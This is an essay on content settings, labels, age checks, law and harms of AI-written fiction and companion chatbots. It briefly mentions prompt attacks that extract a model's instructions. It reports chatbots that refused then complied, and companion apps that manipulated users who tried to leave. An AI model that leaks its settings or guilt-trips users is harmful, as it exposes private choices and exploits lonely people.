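More precise settings reveal more about the user. A rule against sexual violence may suggest that she has survived it, and a request to be asked before a story includes suicide may suggest that she has lost someone to suicide or attempted it herself. A list of the sexual themes she allows is at least as sensitive. On AO3, a reader can exclude a tag without creating an account.

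Encryption gives only partial protection. AI Dungeon encrypts its stories, but Latitude acknowledges that the AI can't process encrypted text, so the game has to decrypt whatever the model needs. The same applies to written settings. A provider could keep them on the user's device and delete its copy after each reply, but its servers would still receive them with each request for a new passage.

Other people may also be able to discover a user's settings. Zhang and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes trick a model into revealing its instructions, and a player in a shared story could try this to learn what another player had excluded. A separate classifier would be safer because the writing model wouldn't need to see the settings, but the writing model would then produce unwanted scenes more often, since nothing would tell it to avoid them. The provider can reduce the risk by recording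 only what the user chose, without asking why, and by keeping the settings away from advertising and from the staff who investigate abuse.

### Whether a label should travel with exported text

A user's content settings no longer protect anyone once she copies a story out of the assistant. If she sends it to a friend or posts it on an archive, the next reader hasn't agreed to see its content. A label attached to the text would help that reader, and the provider's classifier has already produced one.

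In its *AI Dungeon Community Guidelines*, Latitude expects people to rate the stories they publish and encourages them to consider the rating that an AI tool suggests. Private stories need no rating. This is reasonable, because someone who keeps a story private already knows what is in it. But the approach works only inside the game, because a provider can't tell whether someone who copies text elsewhere will share it.

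A permanent label would be hard to enforce and often wrong. Anyone can delete a line at the top of a document, and copying plain text usually removes hidden data. The writer may also cut the torture scene the next day, leaving a warning for a scene that no longer exists. It would be better for the assistant to suggest a label when she exports the story and let her edit or omit it. If she posts the story on AO3, she has to fill in the warnings field, and the suggestion might remind her of a scene from forty turns ago.

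The label should describe only the text, as "graphic violence" does, so that the next reader knows what to expect. A label such as "sexual violence excluded at the user's request" would also reveal something about the writer.

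## Age checks and consent to adult fiction

The user who allowed graphic violence in her courier story was assumed to be an adult. A real provider has to find out whether she is and decide what counts as her agreement. Her consent to a scene is valid if she is an adult, knows roughly what is coming, chooses freely and can change her mind. An age check settles only the first condition, so a user who has shown his passport may still not know that chapter 9 contains a rape.

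An app can make a user's choice less free without forcing it. If the app has a single switch for all adult content, a novelist who needs a torture scene has to accept pornography too. Notifications that urge a user to resume a sexual scene, like the ones Grok's app sent, also make the choice less free.

### A notice, a setting or a question

AO3 uses a notice to ask readers whether they are willing to see adult content, but it doesn't ask their age. Readers have usually seen the story's labels by then, so they are consenting to a single story they know something about. They can withdraw by closing the page. But a 12-year-old can also click through the notice, and registered users who turn it off are no longer asked.

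An account setting applies to everything the user reads from then on. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a single setting that makes the assistant more cautious about graphic violence, sexual or violent role-play, dangerous viral challenges and extreme dieting. Adults can normally turn it on or off. Teenagers can't turn it off themselves, but a parent with a linked account may be able to, in which case the parent consents on the teenager's behalf.

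The setting is also poorly suited to withdrawing consent. OpenAI warns that a change may apply only to new conversations. A user who decides thirty turns into a war story that she has had enough might therefore have to abandon the story for the change to take effect.

In an interactive story, the assistant can instead ask for consent again when a new theme comes up. This suits the form, because users can't agree to the details of a scene that hasn't been written yet. The drawback is that people stop reading questions they see too often, as they do with cookie banners.

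| Condition | AO3's notice | Account setting | Renewed consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The reader is an adult | no check | depends on the provider's age check | depends on the provider's age check |
| She knows what is coming | yes, if the author labeled the story well | only in broad categories | yes, if the assistant describes the scene accurately |
| She chooses freely | one story at a time | often all or nothing | one theme at a time |
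| She can withdraw | closes the page | changes the setting, perhaps too late for this story | declines, or stops the story |

### Asking, estimating and checking documents

Age assurance covers every method of establishing or estimating whether someone is an adult. The simplest is self-declaration, in which the user ticks a box, as on Storychat, or types a date of birth. This is good for privacy because the provider learns very little about the user, but a child can pass the check by lying.

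A provider can also estimate age from behavior. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals its system uses, including how long an account has existed, when the user is active, how usage changes over time and what age the user gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation. The user doesn't have to do anything, but the company has to analyze the user's habits, and it may mistake an adult who asks for algebra help every afternoon for a minor.

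*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) reports 1,050 experiments in which researchers posed as users of different ages on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, then asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. The chatbots were right 93% to 99% of the time when the supposed user had stated an age or a school grade. When the messages contained only hints, such as a favorite cartoon or a sum from second-grade math, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as hints accumulated. None of the five blocked a user it had identified as a child, although their policies generally bar children under 13.

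The study focused on children aged 5 to 11. Telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old is much harder, and a teenager who wants an explicit story has good reason not to mention their age.

Estimating age from a face is also difficult near the limit, because people just under 18 look much like people just over it. British shops therefore ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age before selling them alcohol. An online service can also require users to look well over 18, but then it has to send many young adults to another kind of check.

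Checking identity documents is the most accurate of these methods and the most intrusive. ChatGPT users who want to prove their age go through an outside company, Persona, which may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If it asks for an ID, it checks the date of birth and compares the photo with the selfie. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. Biometric Update, a trade publication, has criticized OpenAI for presenting the selfie check as "fast" and "simple" without plainly calling it biometric.

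An identity document proves only who completed the age check, and not everyone has one. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once she has verified it, so if her younger brother borrows the account, the system will no longer look for signs that a teenager is using it.

Deleting images quickly reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't remove it. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers had broken into a contractor's system and might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users. Some of those users had submitted the photos to appeal decisions about their age. One proposed remedy is a reusable age token. The user proves her age once on her own device, which then sends each website only confirmation that she is over 18.

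### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow more adult content from December, including "erotica for verified adults," as The Independent reported. The post surprised his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, and came hours after OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on well-being. Fortune (2025) reported that the entrepreneur Mark Cuban warned the plan could "backfire hard" because parents would not trust OpenAI's age filters.

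OpenAI did not release the feature in December and moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. On January 20 it announced that it was rolling out age prediction. Accounts that the system classifies as under 18 get extra protection against graphic violence, depictions of self-harm and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. OpenAI said it would default to the safer version when it wasn't sure of someone's age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were soon put in teen mode and objected to giving up privacy to get out of it.

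That same month, the expert council unanimously opposed the adult mode. Its members argued that minors would find ways to access it and that erotica could make adults emotionally dependent on the chatbot. In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again, saying it had more important work to do.

The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had narrowed its planned adult mode to text only, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. An OpenAI spokesperson described the result as smut rather than pornography. The Journal also reported that the company's age system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI replied that the system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

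On March 25 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. Its report, as summarized in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), gave several reasons besides age. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest that were hard to filter out. Some employees didn't see how erotica served the company's mission, and some investors saw a reputational risk with a "relatively small upside." OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

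Gus Hurwitz, a law scholar quoted in Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), saw the retreat first as "simply a pure business decision," since OpenAI was closing other consumer projects and seemed to be preparing to go public. A more accurate age check would therefore have removed only one of several obstacles.

In September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* that ChatGPT's adult mode still had no launch date but that OpenAI had not ruled it out. OpenAI's help page on age prediction, updated in late November, doesn't mention erotica.

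### What a 12% error rate means

The Journal put the number of users under 18 at about 100 million a week. If the system classes 12% of them as adults, it misclassifies:

100 million × 0.12 = 12 million

This is an upper limit on how many minors could have used the adult mode because of such errors, if it had opened to everyone the system classified as an adult. Many of them would never have asked for erotica. But those who did might also have been the most likely to give a false birth date, so the error rate among them could have been above 12%. If OpenAI had required documents, as Altman seemed to promise with the phrase "verified adults", the prediction error would have mattered much less.

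The Next Web reports that roughly 10% of all users could be misclassified. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the figure for minors, because errors about minors and errors about all users are different measures, and the company may have taken them at different times.

OpenAI could let fewer minors through by making the system stricter. A system like this can score each account on how likely its user is to be an adult, and treat the user as an adult if the score is above a threshold. Some 17-year-olds score higher than some 30-year-olds, so raising the threshold excludes more adults as well as more minors.

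The table shows how steep the tradeoff can be. It assumes that scores for minors and adults follow bell curves of equal width, and that the system misclassifies 5% of adults as minors at the threshold where it lets through 12% of minors. The 5% is invented for illustration. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in March 2026, of whom roughly 800 million were adults.

| Minors classed as adults | Adults classed as minors | Minors let through | Adults locked out |
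| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 5% | 12 million | 40 million |
| 5% | 12% | 5 million | 96 million |
| 1% | 31% | 1 million | about 250 million |

Under these assumptions, keeping out the last few million minors would lock out far more adults. Those adults could regain access with a selfie or an ID, so a strict threshold would lead many more people to submit one. Changing the threshold can't improve both columns at once; that would require a system that separates the two curves more widely.

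### ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. It is a set of restrictions and features rather than a separate model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically applies this version to anyone who gives an age in that range or whom its system judges to be under 18. Ortutay's *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Ann O'Leary as saying that it should be safe "even if you don't use parental controls."

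The first tests of ChatGPT for Teens were discouraging, though they didn't involve adult content. *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how a Business Insider reporter asked the chatbot for a school essay. It refused at first, then wrote the essay after a little pushback.

The most thorough test so far is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts between July and late September 2026, about half of them before the launch. They rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18, partly because it often failed to direct teenagers in a crisis to help. ChatGPT did much better on sexual fiction, refusing every request for romantic or sexual role-play before and after the launch.

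ChatGPT handled violent role-play less consistently. OpenAI's rules for minors forbid it in the first person, even when it isn't graphic. When the testers asked for a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, ChatGPT declined, then began narrating it in the next sentence. It also played a father leading his daughter to safety during a shooting at a carnival. This broke the rule, but the scene is milder than much of what teenagers read at school, so the rule may be too broad as well as badly enforced.

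The most important test for an adult mode was whether ChatGPT would detect teenagers who lie about their age. The testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and wrote like young adolescents, sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved these accounts into the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13 and it acknowledged this in its replies. A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on users' long-term habits. But OpenAI had promised to choose the safer version when a user's age was uncertain, and that should include an account a few days old whose user says she is 13.

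OpenAI is not the only company with this problem. Common Sense Media (2026) faulted Grok for doing too little to identify users under 18.

### What the law requires for written fiction

Most age-verification laws target pornographic images and video, and written fiction often falls outside them or is a borderline case. The clearest example is the UK's Online Safety Act, which since July 2025 has required services that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children from seeing it. But the Act, as passed in 2023, exempts text-only pornography. An "Explicit" story on AO3 doesn't trigger the requirement, and a text-only adult mode wouldn't have either, although OpenAI has not given this as a reason for dropping images.

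The exemption doesn't cover content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Services must protect children from such content even when it is only text. A novel that portrays a suicide doesn't necessarily encourage one, but a cautious provider may not want to have to argue that. The Act also applies to nonprofits.

In the United States, the main precedent is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which the Supreme Court decided 6–3 in June 2025. The case concerned a Texas law that requires commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. In two earlier cases about sexual material online, the Court had applied strict scrutiny, a test that speech restrictions seldom survive. This time it applied a more lenient test because it regarded the burden on adults as incidental to keeping minors out. The decision made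 similar laws in other states much easier to defend.

The Texas definition covers descriptions of sexual acts as well as displays of them, so explicit prose could arguably count. It excludes anything with serious literary value for minors. The one-third threshold also excludes most general-purpose assistants, since all fiction makes up only 1.4% of messages to ChatGPT. The definition could cover a commercial app devoted to erotic stories, and some states set a lower threshold, such as a quarter in Kansas.

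These laws cover sexual material but not violence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to treat violence like sexual material. The Texas law therefore doesn't require an age check for the war novelist's torture chapter. A provider that keeps such scenes from teenagers is usually following its own policy.

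California's law on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, has been in force since January 2026. Operators must remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. They must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from showing these users sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. The law doesn't specifically prohibit sexual fiction in words. The GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors and require age verification.

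AO3 expects most of these laws not to apply to it. In November 2025, it told users that the archive was "not currently affected" and that it did not intend to introduce age verification (AO3 News, 2025). It noted that it is noncommercial and doesn't use infinite scroll or recommendations, the techniques that worry many regulators. It was more cautious about the UK, saying only that it was monitoring how the authorities interpret and enforce the Act. That caution seems right, because being a nonprofit helps AO3 under the Texas law but not under the British one.

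### Privacy, free expression and the reply from child safety

The OTW opposes age verification even where it doesn't affect AO3. It argues that age verification laws block open access to information and threaten privacy. In 2025 it joined Wikipedia's operator and others in court briefs against laws in Utah and Mississippi. In an earlier post, it said that vague definitions of harm lead websites to remove anything a government might dislike.

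AO3's security incident in autumn 2026 illustrates the privacy argument against collecting readers' identity documents. Someone may have taken the user database, which holds no real names. If AO3 had collected documents, the thief might also have obtained a list of named people who read explicit fiction, including some in countries where the stories could get them into serious trouble.

Child-safety advocates reply that the alternatives to checking ID don't work. Asking users their age stops only children who answer honestly, and Common Sense Media's accounts show that age estimation can miss a child who openly gives her age. Shops have long asked for proof of age before selling pornography, and the Supreme Court's majority saw no reason to treat a website differently. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, accepted that Texas had a compelling interest in protecting children but would have required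 the state to show that it could not protect them with less burden on adults. She also thought that showing ID to a shop assistant was different from sending it to a website that might keep or leak it.

The case for document checks is weaker for written fiction than for video. A 16-year-old can borrow an explicit novel from many public libraries, and the UK's exemption for text suggests that Parliament also saw a difference. The case for checks is stronger for an interactive story, which adapts to the teenager and can continue for as long as they like.

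A provider that checks identity documents still has to decide whom to check. If it checks only people who ask for explicit fiction, everyone else keeps their privacy, but a record of the check marks someone as wanting such fiction. Checking every user avoids this problem, but then even a novelist who only wants help with punctuation has to show identification.

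## Harms that a reader's consent does not settle

An ID check can establish that a reader is an adult, and a good label can tell her what a chapter contains. Defenders of labels usually think these measures are sufficient. Their argument assumes that any harm from a story falls mainly on its reader, that the reader can judge the story in advance from a description, and that an adult's informed choice is then enough.

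The reasoning is much older than fan fiction. The legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria* means that a person who consents to something suffers no legal wrong from it. In *Offense to Others* (1985), the philosopher Joel Feinberg added that books are unusually easy to avoid, since a closed book upsets nobody, and that offensiveness is therefore a very poor reason to ban one.

The argument from consent works well for the torture chapter, because the officer and the prisoner are invented, and the novelist asked for the scene and can stop reading. It fails most clearly when a story can hurt someone who never reads it. Working instructions for a weapon are as dangerous in a character's dialogue as in a manual, and the reader's consent does not protect the people she might use the weapon on.

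### Real people in invented scenes

Real-person fiction puts real people, usually celebrities, into made-up plots. AO3 allows it even if it is explicit or unflattering, and even if its subject is a minor or almost unknown. Under AO3's content policy, writing such a story is never harassment in itself, but an author who makes sure the subject sees it, for example by dedicating it to her as a gift, may be harassing her. Authors may use public facts, such as a singer's age or home city, but may not reveal private ones.

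These rules protect the singer from being shown the story against her will, but they give her no say over whether it exists. Labels don't help her much either, since a tag with her name makes the story easier for everyone to find. For a famous adult the harm is usually slight, because readers of a tagged story know it is made up. A rule against inventing things about powerful people would also end satire.

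English prosecutors charged Darryn Walker with publishing an obscene article after he posted a story about the kidnap, rape and murder of the pop group Girls Aloud. They did so partly because they believed that the group's young fans could easily come across it. The case collapsed in 2009 after a defense expert concluded that only people searching for such material would find it. The prosecution therefore depended on who was likely to read the story, and the singers' own interests played little part in it.

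Explicit fiction is more likely to be about a private person when an AI assistant writes it on request. Few people would look on an archive for an explicit story about an accountant in Leeds, but an assistant writes for one user, who may be her colleague. The provider can't know whether he will share the story. If he sends it to her or passes it around the office, he is harassing her, whatever label it carries. People disagree about whether he has wronged her if he never shows it to anyone.

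A provider often can't know whether a story depicts a real person, because most fictional characters share a name with someone real. It could still refuse sexual stories about a private person when the user has made clear that she is real, while allowing satire of politicians. SpaceXSI's ban on sexual depictions of real people's likenesses is broader than this.

### Sexual fiction about minors

AO3 accepts stories and drawings that show characters under 18 having sex, provided they carry the right rating and warning. But it prohibits sexual photographs of children and any image that could pass for one. If a work contains underage sexual content, AO3's committee may order the removal of all photorealistic images of people, whatever their apparent age.

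AI companies don't make that distinction. In April 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others jointly committed to child-safety measures developed with Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse. OpenAI's ban on sexual content involving minors covers fiction. According to *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company closes the accounts of users who ask for sexual stories about minors. If apparent abuse images are involved, it also reports the user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports.

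One reason OpenAI gives for distrusting the label "fiction" here is that some users have uploaded real abuse images as part of a role-play and tried to get the model to continue the scene. An archive that hosts finished text seldom faces this problem.

The law on written material differs a good deal between countries.

| Country | Written sexual fiction about minors |
| --- | --- |
| United States | Child pornography laws cover images, not text. A story is illegal if a court finds it obscene. |
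| Canada | Illegal if it advocates sex with minors, or if it mainly describes such sex for a sexual purpose. Art is a defense unless it poses an undue risk to minors. |
| United Kingdom | Laws on indecent images don't cover text, but publishing an obscene story is an offense. So is possessing a guide to abusing children. |
| Australia | Illegal if it describes someone who is, or is implied to be, a child in a sexual way that reasonable people would find offensive. |

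AO3 tells its users that such fiction is "generally legal" in the United States, but it can be prosecuted as obscenity. Prosecutions over prose are rare because American courts call a work obscene only if, among other things, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Still, in 2021 a federal court in Texas sentenced Thomas Arthur, who ran a subscription website of stories about child sexual abuse, to 40 years in prison on charges covering both text and drawings.

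In Canada, prosecutors charged the horror writer Yvan Godbout with child pornography offences over a retelling of *Hansel and Gretel* in which a father rapes his daughter. A Quebec judge acquitted him in 2020 and held that parts of the legal definition of child pornography were unconstitutional because they covered novels like his.

Australia has gone furthest. 1News' *Sydney author penned 'offensive' child abuse novel, court finds* (2026) describes the case of Lauren Mastrosa, whose self-published novel is about an 18-year-old woman who role-plays as a toddler with an older man. The court found her guilty on three charges. Only 21 advance readers had seen the novel. According to AAP's *Gasps as ex-charity worker avoids jail over abuse book*, she received an 18-month community corrections order instead of prison and appealed immediately.

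The heroine is an adult, so a fan story with the same plot wouldn't need AO3's "Underage Sex" warning. An AI company that serves both countries can't satisfy Australian law by copying AO3's rule. A single absolute ban is much simpler to run, but this book shows that even a ban on "minors" leaves some cases unclear.

### The case for a ban and the case against it

The most careful argument for restricting invented material comes from *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), in which Canada's Supreme Court accepted that such material may make abuse seem normal to offenders, feed their fantasies and help them persuade children to cooperate. The court required a reasoned fear of harm, not scientific proof. It also exempted writing that people produce alone and keep to themselves, but text from a company's model might not qualify because the user didn't write it alone.

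Child-safety bodies add that AI makes child exploitation easier. Michelle DeLaune, the head of NCMEC, writes in OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* that generative AI is speeding it up by "lowering barriers, increasing scale, and enabling new forms of harm." Images are the main concern, since they can show real children and overwhelm the investigators trying to find those children. Stories do neither, so the argument from scale is weaker for text.

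Free-expression groups reply that a ban on fiction protects nobody. "Abuse requires an actual victim," writes Keisha D. "Fiction, by definition, has none." The US Supreme Court made a similar point about computer-generated images made without real children in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Keisha D points out that many survivors of abuse write about it, and that a law that treats their stories like photographs of a crime would punish some of the people it is supposed to help. In an essay for FIRE, Macy rejects the assumption, increasingly common among fans, that depicting harmful behavior encourages it.

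The claim that fiction has no victim is too strong. AO3 allows explicit stories about real minors, and a 15-year-old actor who finds one about himself has a fair complaint. The claim is also weaker for role-play, where the user may be a child or may be rehearsing what he means to say to one. But for an invented character in a finished story, critics of a ban are right that there is very little evidence of harm.

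An assistant's refusal also restricts writers less than a criminal law does. A survivor whose assistant won't write a scene can still write it herself and publish it on AO3 or elsewhere, whereas Godbout faced prison for what he wrote. Someone can therefore oppose Australia's law and still accept OpenAI's rule.

Providers can soften enforcement without changing the rule. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT now interrupts people who try to find abuse material, explains the consequences and points them to help. It also deletes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, with longer restrictions for repeated violations. If a system like this wrongly flags a novelist, she loses the draft in that conversation and a day's access, but keeps her account.

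### What written fiction does to its readers

A story could also hurt other people by changing how its readers behave. Much of the debate about this relies on research on video pornography, which has produced conflicting findings. *A Meta-Analysis of Pornography Consumption and Actual Acts of Sexual Aggression in General Population Studies* (Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus, 2016) combined 22 studies from seven countries and found that people who watched more pornography were more likely to have been sexually aggressive. *Pornography and Sexual Aggression* (Ferguson and Hartley, 2022) found no link for nonviolent pornography and only a weak one for violent pornography, possibly because aggressive people prefer it. Neither result applies to prose, because readers imagine the scene and no performer takes part.

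There is far less research on books. In *Fiction or Not?*, Bonomi and colleagues (2014) surveyed 655 American women aged 18 to 24 about *Fifty Shades of Grey*, an erotic novel that began as fan fiction. Readers were more likely than non-readers to report binge drinking, disordered eating and a verbally abusive partner. The women were surveyed only once, so the abuse may well have come before the book, and women with a controlling boyfriend might have been curious about a novel that features one.

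Experiments can show whether the reading or the behavior came first, but only for small, short-term effects. In *Backbiting and Bloodshed in Books*, Coyne and colleagues (2012) gave students a story containing either physical violence or social cruelty, such as spreading rumors. Those who read about physical violence were then more aggressive in a task that let them blast an opponent with noise, while those who read about social cruelty were nastier in other ways. Blasting a stranger with noise is much less serious than assault, and the experiment did not measure behavior outside the laboratory.

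How a story treats its subject may matter as much as what it shows. *Love Means Never Having to Be Careful* (Diekman, McDonald and Gardner, 2000) found that women who read more romance novels had more negative attitudes to condoms. When the researchers had women read romance passages that included safe sex, the women's attitudes became more positive. AO3's "Explicit" rating could be right for a story with or without safe sex.

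The same experiment suggests that sexual fiction can teach people something useful. In that small trial, 27 women with low sexual desire read either erotic stories or a self-help book for six weeks, and both groups improved by similar amounts. There was no group that read nothing, so some of the gain may have come from taking part. Milena Popova argues in *Dubcon* (2021) that fan fiction about doubtful consent helps readers think through pressures that sex education often skips, but Popova based this on close reading of stories and their communities and did not measure what readers learned.

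Fan fiction also gives some people a place to work out who they are. Dym, Brubaker, Fiesler and Semaan (2019) interviewed 31 LGBTQ fan fiction writers for *"Coming Out Okay"*, and many had used stories to explore an identity before they could be open about it. Part of the benefit came from other fans reading and responding to the stories. An assistant can help someone write such a story in private, which may be all a frightened teenager wants, but it can't provide responses from other fans.

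The evidence of benefit is best for writing about trauma. In *Experimental Disclosure and Its Moderators*, Frattaroli (2006) combined 146 randomized studies and found that writing about one's own difficult experiences helps a little, with an average correlation of about 0.08. Writing about an imaginary trauma may also help. Greenberg, Wortman and Stone (1996) had women with a history of trauma write about their own trauma, an imaginary one or something trivial. Over the next month, both groups that wrote about trauma visited the doctor for illness less often than the group that wrote about something trivial. The women did the writing themselves, so it is uncertain whether reading a scene written by a model would help.

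### How a generator differs from an archive

Even when nobody else is at risk, a label works only if the reader can learn from it what she is agreeing to. A story on AO3 is the same for everyone who opens it, and she can check the tags, the length and the comments before she starts. Nobody can give her that information about an interactive story, because it hasn't been written yet when she agrees to it.

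The model also responds to the reader. If she lingers on a cruel character, the story may give her more of him, and after a few weeks she may be reading something she would have filtered out at the start. A label describes a single piece of content, but ConnectSafely, an online-safety nonprofit, carries a statement supporting new child-safety legislation that locates the risks of AI in "context, interaction, and duration of use, not individual pieces of content."

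An assistant can always write another scene, whereas a novel ends and even the longest fan fiction runs out of posted chapters. Some products also make it awkward to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye, including guilt and descriptions of physically holding the user back. These tactics kept people talking longer.

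A private conversation also has no third person in it to raise concerns. On AO3, commenters can object that a chapter makes abuse look romantic, or ask a writer whether she is all right. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports interviews with young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions, most of whom described the effect on them as positive. One woman said that her companion's nudging had made her much better at taking her medication. One man stopped both his medication and his therapy after his companion helped him manage stress in other ways. He was pleased with the result and may have been right to stop, but no doctor or friend had a chance to disagree.

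These differences are matters of degree. A novelist who asks for one chapter and pastes it into her manuscript uses an assistant much as she would use an archive, while someone who role-plays with the same character every night for a year uses it differently, even if every scene would get the same label.

### Studies of companion chatbots

Companion use of AI is common enough for its effects to matter. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and about two thirds had asked it for advice. Those who treated it as a friend were lonelier, although 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found significant emotional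 or social use among 27% of American adults who use the internet.

Unlike a survey, a randomized trial can test whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 American adults spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming.

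The trial's result is reassuring for the average person who uses a chatbot lightly. Participants who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a larger effect on their interactions with family and friends. The trial was too small to rule out modest effects, and people paid to chat with Replika may differ from those who seek it out.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial of chatbot friendliness, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They built five versions of one model, from cold and formal to very warm, by directly adjusting its internal activity. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to chat with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people chatted only once.

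In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship. Four weeks of use did not detectably improve anyone's psychological or social health.

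These results are the best evidence against the premise that an informed choice is enough. A user deciding on the first day would have overestimated how much she would keep enjoying the warmer chatbot, and by the last day she wanted it more but liked it less. A label couldn't have corrected that, because she already knew exactly what kind of chatbot it was. The effects were modest, though, and being sad to lose a pleasant routine isn't an illness. Giving the model access to a user's earlier chats, a common worry, made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful she found it.

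The amount of use seems to matter, but the evidence is weaker. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open conversation. People who spent more time with it ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. However, participants chose how long to spend, so lonelier people may have used it more. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the trial had no group without a chatbot.

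*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these studies to follow people for about a year. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented personas, many of them characters from books and television. It reached 439 of those users again after an average of 12 months. Those who remained heavily engaged had lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link. The link was very weak, with a standardized effect of about 0.02 to 0.03. The second survey measured chatbot use, social contact and well-being at the same time, so people may have turned to chatbots because they had become isolated.

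None of these studies specifically tested sexual or violent role-play. Their findings give much more reason for concern about lonely people and heavy use than for refusing an adult a particular scene.

### Character.AI

The most serious allegations about companion role-play come from lawsuits. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to Character.AI chatbots, including one modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that the chatbot drew him into a sexual and emotional relationship and failed to respond properly when he spoke of suicide. Other families brought similar cases. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had close business ties to the company, agreed to settle several of them, so no jury decided what part the chatbot had played.

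An "Explicit" rating or an "Underage Sex" warning would not have described the danger of the Daenerys chatbot, which spoke to the teenage boy by name, answered whatever he told it and was available every night. He could have read a story about Daenerys and a teenage boy on AO3, with a warning, and closed the page.

Character.AI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters and instead offered them "Stories", interactive fiction in which they choose between set options. Fox News reports that OpenAI's limits on role-play for teenagers apply even when a user presents the role-play as fiction.

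Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Its users' private role-plays then became an asset for sale, and users who had agreed to a sexual scene with a chatbot had not had that in mind. Forty-two attorneys general objected, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In early December, Character.AI said that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval, and that the sale would include user data, except the accounts and data of under-18s.

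### Which cases a label can settle

The premises hold for some requests and fail for others, so it makes sense to sort requests by who could be harmed and how.

| Request | Who could be harmed | What is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Torture chapter in a war novel | the reader | label |
| Non-graphic novel about surviving childhood abuse | the reader | label |
| Satire of a politician | the politician, slightly | label as fiction |
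| Explicit love scene between invented adults | a minor who reads it | label and age check |
| Long sexual or violent role-play | a minor, or an adult who becomes dependent | label, age check and limits on the product |
| Explicit story about a real colleague | the colleague | refusal |
| Sexual content about minors | children, though the evidence for text is thin | refusal |
| Working instructions for a weapon | strangers | refusal |

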